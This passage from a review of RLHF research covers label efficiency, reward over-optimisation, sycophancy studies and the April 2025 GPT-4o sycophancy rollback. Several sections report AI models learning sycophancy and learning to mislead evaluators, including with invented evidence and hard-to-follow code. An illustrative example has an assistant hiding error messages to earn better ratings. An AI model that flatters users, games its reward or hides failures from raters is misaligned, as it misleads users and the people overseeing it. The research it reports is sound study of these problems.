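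Dividing the total shortfall by T, the number of comparisons, gives the average shortfall per comparison, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T^(1/(β+2)). If β is 0.1, halving this average takes about 4.3 times as many comparisons. Earlier guarantees had a faster rate but contained factors that grow exponentially with r/β, like the one that traps VPO.

A developer can't use the theorem to work out how many labels to buy. Even with no penalty for drifting, the bound includes a term proportional to A²√T, where A is the number of possible answers and T is the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is therefore no better than assuming the worst possible result every time until T exceeds A⁴. That takes 10,000 comparisons with 10 possible answers and 100 million with 100, and a language model has far more than 100 possible answers to almost any question. The theorem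 is more useful for choosing which comparisons to ask for.

### Efficient Exploration at Scale

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested how much choices of this kind can help when training a real language model. The team at Google DeepMind started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already learned from demonstrations. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, with one comparison per prompt.

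The offline baseline collects all its comparisons on answers from the starting model, fits a reward model, and then trains the language model. The online version works in batches of 64 prompts. After each batch, it adjusts the reward model slightly, then the language model, and the updated language model generates the answers for the next batch. The online version also trains on a second batch of 64 prompts without preference labels, using only the reward model's scores.

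Each adjustment to the language model starts from the reward model's estimate, p, of the chance that a rater would prefer an answer to its rival. The training signal for the answer is

p − 0.5 + ε

An answer becomes more likely if its signal is positive and less likely if it is negative. The researchers call the small constant ε an affirmative nudge. Suppose p is 0.8 for the first answer, so it is 0.2 for the second. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.3 and −0.3. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, they are +0.35 and −0.25. If the answers are equally good, both get +0.05 instead of zero.

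Without the nudge, the model improved for a while during online training and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues delayed the collapse by making smaller adjustments, but the model still ended up worse than with the nudge. Their evidence for the nudge is experimental. A plausible explanation is that making an answer less likely moves probability to other text, including nonsense that no rater has seen, and the nudge moves a little of it back to answers the model writes.

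The last improvement is in choosing which pairs of answers raters compare. The researchers added 100 small networks to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. The networks start from different random values and learn from the same rater choices, so their predictions tend to be similar for familiar kinds of answer and differ for unfamiliar ones. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. Each network predicts the rater's choice for each pair, and the algorithm sends the rater the pair for which the predictions vary most.

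For example, all 100 networks may predict a 50% chance that a rater will prefer the first answer in one pair. In another pair, half the networks predict 10% and the other half 90%. The average is 50% both times, so a method that looks only for evenly balanced predictions, as PEBBLE usually did, treats the pairs the same. But the rater's choice on the second pair is more useful, because it will show which half of the networks is wrong. A choice on the first pair will change the networks little, since they all predict even odds. In a prompt from the paper that asks whether a comment is positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

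With all these features, the model needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

### How far to trust the result

The paper also projects a thousandfold gain, with a million choices doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's results,

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. Their data stop at 200,000 choices, so the offline curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many as they tried. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison with the starting model. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the efficient method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million choices would be about 230.

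The tenfold gain was measured, but a reward model made all the choices, not people. The reward model was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and Google had trained it on real human feedback. It also calculated the win rates on 1,000 new prompts. Like the simulated teacher of 2017, it chose exactly as the learning algorithm assumed, and its preferences never changed. Asghari and colleagues argue that its judgements are far more complex than anything the smaller model could represent, so the results are more likely to carry over to people. That is a reasonable argument about how hard its preferences were to learn, but it doesn't show that they were right.

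The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method learns a given judge's preferences from fewer labels, but weak evidence that the answers improved. The paper shows one mathematics problem that the efficient model solved and the offline model got wrong, but the researchers chose it as an illustration.

Practical matters could also shrink the gain. The offline baseline is easy to beat, and developers such as Anthropic were already collecting comparisons from updated models in 2022. The team's periodic version, which retrains after every 25,600 choices, also beat the offline one. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes over 300 rounds, and training has to pause for the raters in each round. Lambert describes suppliers that deliver labels weekly. People may also take longer to judge informative pairs than near-duplicates, while the simulated teacher judges both equally quickly.

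### Learning the raters' errors sooner

Suppose the raters in the earlier example, who like confident answers to medical questions, choose the more accurate answer 80% of the time on ordinary pairs. When a confident wrong answer is paired with a hesitant right one, they choose the right one only 20% of the time. The table shows how likely the majority of labels is to favour the better answer.

| Labels on this kind of pair | Ordinary pairs | Confident error against hesitant truth |
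|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% |
| 9 | 98% | 2% |

More labels correct raters' occasional mistakes on ordinary pairs, but they make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer on pairs that raters consistently misjudge. A more efficient method might learn as much from one label as an older method does from nine, because it applies each answer to many similar pairs. It would then reach 98% on ordinary pairs and 2% on the others with a ninth of the labels. If raters with the same habits judged the results, its win rate would rise faster throughout.

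Choosing informative pairs doesn't prevent this. At first, the 100 networks make different predictions about confident errors, so the algorithm requests labels for them. Once all the networks predict that raters will prefer confidence, the algorithm stops requesting those labels, because the variation between predictions measures uncertainty about what raters will choose.

A developer who needs fewer labels could spend more on each one to get better judgements. If 20,000 labels are as effective as 200,000, a budget of $500,000 allows $25 for each comparison instead of $2.50. That would pay for several minutes of a doctor's time, which might be enough to catch confidently stated errors.

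### More labels and more practice

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on more than 200,000 prompts against a fixed reward model. Its reward rose steadily, but its results on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly at first and then hardly at all. Asghari and colleagues contrast their own results with these, which they describe as showing insignificant gains even from much more preference data. However, the data that brought little gain were prompts, which need no new human judgements.

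Hou and colleagues used 11,000 mathematics questions to train a reward model, varying the number of questions and the number of solutions to each. Increasing either number improved the model's ability to pick out correct solutions. For the same total amount of data, new questions helped more than extra solutions to old ones. The labels recorded whether solutions were correct, so the result may not hold for human preferences. On a test of general chat, the language model did worse with a larger reward model than with a smaller one, and the researchers suggest that the larger one had fitted the noise in people's choices.

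The two studies are compatible because Hou's model trained for longer against a fixed reward model, while Asghari's reward model received new labels on the language model's current outputs. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also reports that adding newly collected training data could make a model worse, and attributes this to a shortage of good prompts.

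### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes one of the usual steps. It starts from the formula for the best policy under the penalised objective, π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

The constant Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

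P(person prefers y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D))

D = β log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))

Training adjusts the language model directly until these probabilities fit people's choices. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the model twice as likely to give the first answer and half as likely to give the second. D is then 0.14, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is 53%. For that prediction to reach 73%, the odds of the model giving the first answer rather than the second would have to grow by a factor of about 22,000 from where they started.

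DPO saves computing and engineering work, but each comparison still needs a judge. It also usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it has the coverage problem. When Asghari and colleagues tried online training without a reward model, their best version did somewhat better than their offline baseline but was not competitive with their online method. A reward model can score any number of new answers between human judgements.

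### Replacing the human judge

AI feedback replaces most of the human labels. A language model compares the answers, often following written instructions, as in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*. Lambert notes that many teams new to RLHF use no human data and rely on AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. Asghari and colleagues also trained on AI feedback in their experiment. When labels cost almost nothing, their number matters much less than the accuracy of the judging model. A model that learned to judge from human choices may also have learned the raters' errors.

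For some tasks, a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical solution with the known result or running code against tests. In Lambert's example, a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with g, a program can check the first letters but not whether the poem is any good. Developers can use such checks directly as rewards, or to produce comparisons automatically, with a correct answer preferred to an incorrect one.

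These checks can score a language model's answers automatically, much as the row count scores a game of Tetris. Hou and colleagues trained one reward model on correctness labels for mathematics and programming and on preferences for conversation. They also graded each step of mathematical solutions automatically by having a model continue from that step many times and counting how often it reached the right answer. The resulting reward model was better at choosing mathematical solutions, but it wasn't reliably better on science questions or programming.

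### How developers divide the work

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still describes the standard sequence as training on demonstrations, fitting a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. It treats DPO as a one-stage alternative, and AI feedback and rewards from programs that check answers as extensions. Developers can combine these methods, using programs to check tasks with definite answers and people or AI models to judge the rest.

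Lambert's chapter, which describes practice as of 2026, says teams that buy human comparisons try to collect them in several rounds, using answers from their current models. Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 rounds. The early weeks of a contract go mostly towards agreeing on what counts as a good answer, and teams discard more of the data from those weeks. Besides comparing answers, people now mainly write prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Lambert expects AI feedback to take over more of the judging, but the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is not public. He knows of no open model released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so outsiders can't work out how many labels a current assistant needed.

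## Experiments on optimising an imperfect model of human judgement

A reward model can give a bad answer a high score no matter how many labels a developer buys. The model may have predicted the raters' judgement wrongly, so that they would reject the answer if they saw it. The raters may have misjudged such answers themselves, so that the model learned their mistake. Or training may have changed the answers in ways that make people judge them less accurately, for example by hiding a failure. Researchers have studied these problems with different kinds of experiment because each requires a different standard of correct judgement.

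### When the reward model misreads the raters

The Atari agents that found loopholes in frozen reward models showed that over-optimisation happens, but not how fast it grows. Measuring this would require human judgements at every stage of training, which would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, and treated its scores as correct by definition. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, called proxies, were trained on most of these labels. The researchers then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

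They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method, best-of-n sampling. The language model doesn't change. It writes n answers, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

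reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2βd, so it peaks where d = α/2β, at a height of α²/4β. If, for illustration, α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. The gold score is 1 at the peak and falls back to zero, the score of the original model, at d = 4.

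The proxy's score keeps rising after the gold model's score peaks, so a developer who sees only the proxy's score can't tell when to stop. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy scored this answer almost four times as high as "A sponge", but the gold model scored it much lower. Results for single questions are erratic, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions.

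Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the curve than a close fit to the data used to choose it.

Random error in the proxy can't explain why quality falls. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in score is then a real gain in quality, so quality still rises. The researchers think quality falls mainly because the proxy misjudges answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops improving answers.

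In these experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model worked no better than stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though the researchers warn that other training settings might change this result.

### Larger reward models, ensembles and fresh labels

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so quality peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels improved results, but training four times on the same labels did not. The size of the language model made little difference, with the 1.2 and 6 billion parameter models peaking at almost the same KL divergence.

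Collecting fresh labels during training should help too. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the final gold score. By this formula, going from one round to two helps as much as going from five to ten. They didn't test this prediction, and they assumed that α and β stay the same from round to round.

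*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF. The most reliable approach was to pool the comparisons from all rounds and restart the language model from its supervised version each round. Reward models with 160 million parameters consistently beat those with 70 million. The paper also tested ensembles, which combine several reward models and which a survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), recommends for estimating how uncertain a score is. Ensembles helped more when each model was larger, but they take extra time and memory. Averaging the models' parameters into a single model usually performed about the same.

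Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

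In the 2022 experiments, the gold model and the proxies were all versions of GPT-3, so they may have shared errors that made the proxies look more reliable than they would be with people. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model based on Llama, and proxies from a different family, Qwen, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and proposed a different curve, combining a square root and a logarithm, which fitted better than linear or square-root growth in every setting tested. The exact shape of the 2022 curves is therefore less certain than the general pattern.

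All these experiments assume that the judge is right. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, because real labellers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

### When raters prefer agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it and less if the user claimed to dislike it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

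Developers had trained all five on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the feedback. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic and had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A simple statistical model using these features predicted the raters' choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

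Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. But a reward model can learn a small bias from many comparisons, and training can then exploit it.

For a more direct test, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write persuasive answers that agreed with each one. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored them below a correction that explained the user's mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. This was a harder test than ordinary labelling, because the crowdworkers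 had no internet access and the agreeing answers were unusually persuasive, each being the best of 4,096 attempts.

The raters in this test were not the people who held the mistaken belief. In some projects, the person who writes a question also judges the answers, and may reward agreement with her own mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that such projects produce more sycophantic models, but they haven't tested this.

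A better judge greatly reduced sycophancy. The researchers told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and had a judge select the best. About 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic when the judge was Claude 2's reward model, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred truthful answers. A simpler remedy was to put a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation that the reward model scored, but this reduced sycophancy much less than the ideal judge did.

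### How optimisation amplifies a bias

When answers were optimised against the Claude 2 reward model, some kinds of sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning, while best-of-n sampling with up to 32 answers reduced others. Shapira and colleagues explain how both can happen. Under the penalised objective described earlier, training reweights each answer by exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Sycophancy therefore rises if the average of exp(r/β) is higher among answers that agree with the user's mistake than among those that correct it.

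The exponential gives great weight to the highest scores, so whether optimisation makes a behaviour more or less common can depend on how hard the developer optimises. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time and corrects them otherwise. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 90% score 0 and the other 10% are charming enough to score 3, so agreeing answers average 0.3, which is lower than the average for corrections.

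| Penalty strength β | Share of answers that agree after training |
|---|---|
| 10 | 48% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 85% |

A developer who tried only weak optimisation would conclude that this reward model reduces sycophancy.

To find out how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-n sampling made a language model more sycophantic on those questions as n grew, and less sycophantic on the rest.

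They also derived the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement. Each agreeing answer loses

λ = β log(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among corrections. If m₁ is lower than m₀, no penalty is needed. In the table's last row, λ is 0.86, which brings the share of agreeing answers back to 50%. The researchers didn't test this formula. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward did reduce sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. Any such penalty needs a program that can recognise agreement, and a language model may learn to agree in ways that the program misses.

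### Sycophancy before preference training

A penalty of this kind can at best return a model to its starting level of sycophancy, which may already be high. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open model families whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers before and after preference training.

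| Behaviour | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase came in a final stage of reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks rather than preferences, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points.

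Yang and colleagues conclude that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning cause most sycophancy. Their result shows that preference training is not the main source in these models, but it doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger language models that had already had preference training, so the smaller models may have copied sycophancy that began with other raters. The preference data also favoured sycophancy, as Sharma's did. In all three model families, the answers marked as better were on average more sycophantic than those marked as worse, by a measure based on the model's internal activity.

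Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that studies disagree partly because they measure different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. If the prompt included someone's claim about the answer, even models with only pre-training moved towards it, and a professor's claim moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. But when a user objected after the model had answered, these models mostly kept their answers, while versions with further training often changed them, even after only supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced this tendency in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2. They also cite a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues in which the behaviour grew mainly during preference training.

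Counting changed answers can also mislead. A model changes its answer only if the user's suggestion outweighs the margin by which the model originally favoured its answer, and later training made these margins 2 to 20 times as large. After that training, a model may change its answer less often even though the suggestion influences it just as much.

These mixed results fit Shapira's account, in which preference training can increase or reduce sycophancy depending on the reward model and the starting model. It is also somewhat unclear what the tests measure. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy doesn't examine how people perceive the answers. In Yang's tests, for instance, other language models decided which answers were sycophantic.

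### Answers that become harder to judge

Training may raise a rater's error rate by teaching a model to make the kinds of mistake she tends to miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote short programs.

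For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model with a general reward model, trained on users' preferences from the website Chatbot Arena, and another with a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had judged programs mostly by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

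They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training. The evaluators had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know which model had produced an answer.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
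|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the second row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. They weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes for the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. Most evaluators also did worse individually, so the result wasn't due to a few people who were easily misled.

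The reading models had learned to defend wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on running their own tests, which faulty programs often passed.

Wen's team also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is strong evidence that the reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

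It is harder to tell how much of the harm came from human judgement. The programming reward was a fixed rule that imitated a weakness the researchers had already seen in people. In the reading task, the reward models may have predicted their raters' judgements wrongly as well as reproducing the raters' mistakes. The specific reward model was trained on judgements made without a time limit, yet it led to the largest rise in evaluators' errors. This suggests that giving raters more time is not enough. However, those raters had judged arguments written by people or GPT-4, so the reward model may have scored the new model's arguments unreliably.

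The evaluators had three minutes, too little time for most people to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. People with more time or expertise might have caught more errors, but Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability. They suggest that language models could help raters by writing critiques, generating test cases or debating each other. They did not test these aids, and they note that most earlier studies had not tried them on subtle, misleading errors.

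Wen and colleagues tested one automatic detector, which looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. In earlier work, a similar detector had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, at spotting faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. Wen's detector did little better than chance on the model from Wen's experiment.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

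Even a careful rater can reward the wrong behaviour if she doesn't see everything that matters, as with the 2017 robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what training produces in such cases. They assumed that the rater forms a belief about what happened from what she sees, then prefers the run she expects to have the higher return.

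One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The numbers here are invented. A successful installation is worth 6 and a visible failure −5. A hidden failure is worth −6 because the user will struggle to find the fault. Skipping the installation is worth 0. Half of all attempts succeed. If the log is silent, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, so she values it at −1.2.

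| Policy | True average | Average as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1.2 |
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.4 |

Training on her choices teaches the assistant to hide errors. If she thought that 90% of silent logs meant a hidden failure, she would value hiding at only 0.3, and the assistant would learn to show errors.

Suspicious raters can cause a different problem. Some installations print nothing when they succeed, and a rater may assume that the assistant did nothing. The assistant can then earn a better rating by producing long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang's team call this overjustification, and they call hiding errors deceptive inflation. Neither term requires that the system intend to deceive.

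Their main theorem is that one of the two must occur whenever training on partial views leads to the wrong policy. It assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. The proof starts from

apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

where each term is an average over what the policy does. Suppose training produces a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is actually worse. Its apparent return is higher and its true return is lower, so the rater must either overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Overestimating it more is deceptive inflation, and underestimating it less is overjustification.

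More comparisons can't fix this, so Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm a description of what the rater could see and what she would believe. They tested this in four small simulated cases where ordinary training chose the wrong policy, and it found the best policy in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the rater's choices didn't contain enough information to identify the best policy. The method also needs an exact description of the rater's beliefs, which would be very hard to get from a real person. Letting raters see more is a simpler remedy where possible.

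### Checks that do not depend on approval

In Tetris, a bad trainer shows up as a lower row count. In Wen's experiment, the raters' approval rose while they became worse at recognising errors. A developer who tracked only approval would have reported an improvement of 6 to 14 points. The researchers found the problem by using answer keys and full sets of program tests, which they kept out of the training reward.

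A developer can run a similar check by paying experts to verify a sample of answers slowly, without using the results for training. The sample has to be fairly large. If experts verify 250 answers from each of two models that are each right about half the time, chance alone can easily produce a 9-percentage-point difference. Detecting a 2-point difference reliably would require at least 4,800 answers from each model. That is still far fewer than the tens of thousands of comparisons in a typical training set, though each verification takes much longer than a comparison.

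Such a check has to cover more than the training reward does. Wen's programming problems had an average of 34 tests each, but the training reward used only two easy tests. A developer who checked the trained model with only those two would have missed most of its faults, as the evaluators' own simple tests often did. For questions with no agreed answer, such as personal advice, experts can still verify facts and look for flattery.

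## Deployed assistants and whose preferences they learned

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that users had liked in trials and began withdrawing it within days because it was sycophantic. According to the company's two accounts of the episode, it gave users' approval more weight than its own testers' doubts.

### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

The update changed GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains such models on several reward signals at once. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to how the model used memory.

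The new signal was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer has the higher weighted average as long as the thumbs signal has less than 40% of the weight. If that weight starts at 20% and two changes each add 15 percentage points, the honest answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering one scores higher after both.

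OpenAI's offline tests of areas such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users a new version and compares the results, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI weighed the good test results against a few testers' unease and decided to release the update.

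The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

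The A/B test was poor protection because, like the new reward signal, it mostly measured whether users liked the answers. The testers' unease was the only warning from a different source. Within a week of the rollback, OpenAI promised to let such concerns block a release even when A/B results look good, to test for sycophancy before release, and to consider an opt-in trial phase. It was then too early to know whether these measures would work.

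In its first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, but probably a better one, because a user who acts on bad advice may have learned that it was bad by the time she is asked again.

### What observation can attribute to feedback training

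The timing is strong evidence that the update made ChatGPT more sycophantic, but not of how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train two versions that differed only in whether they used them, then compare the answers using something other than users' approval.

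*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. At 100 million conversations a day, those rates would mean roughly 76,000 and 300,000 conversations daily. Software development, about 40% of use, carried minimal risk. These figures help developers decide where to look, but they describe only potential harm. The study also can't show whether preference training was the cause, because it had no version of the assistant without that training for comparison.

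Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 11,587 prompts and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. This is good evidence that sycophancy was common in these models, but it doesn't show which stage of training caused it.

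### What agreeable assistants do to users

Researchers can measure the effects of sycophancy directly by randomly assigning people to different assistants. Cheng's team ran three such experiments. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight turns. The table shows how much endorsing replies changed people's ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with critical ones.

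| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Yet people rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality and were more willing to return to the source. Telling them that an AI had written a reply made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence.

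Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so the criticism may have caused some of the difference by making people doubt themselves. They found that replies meant to be neutral often came across as approval. In the third experiment, nobody else judged the conflict, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The ratings measure what people intended to do, not whether they later reconciled.

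A larger experiment comparing a sycophantic assistant with no assistant had a more reassuring result. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an assistant or didn't, then decided. The ordinary assistant gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but chatting still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the choices varied). Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen. On tasks with correct answers, chatting improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

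Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments. An assistant prompted to be more sycophantic did less to bring people closer together, but it did not push them further apart than having no assistant.

The two studies are compatible. In both, a more agreeable assistant left people closer to their original view than a less agreeable one did. But the studies compare the agreeable assistant with different alternatives, and people may find it easier to discount flattery about an investment than about their own behaviour in a quarrel.

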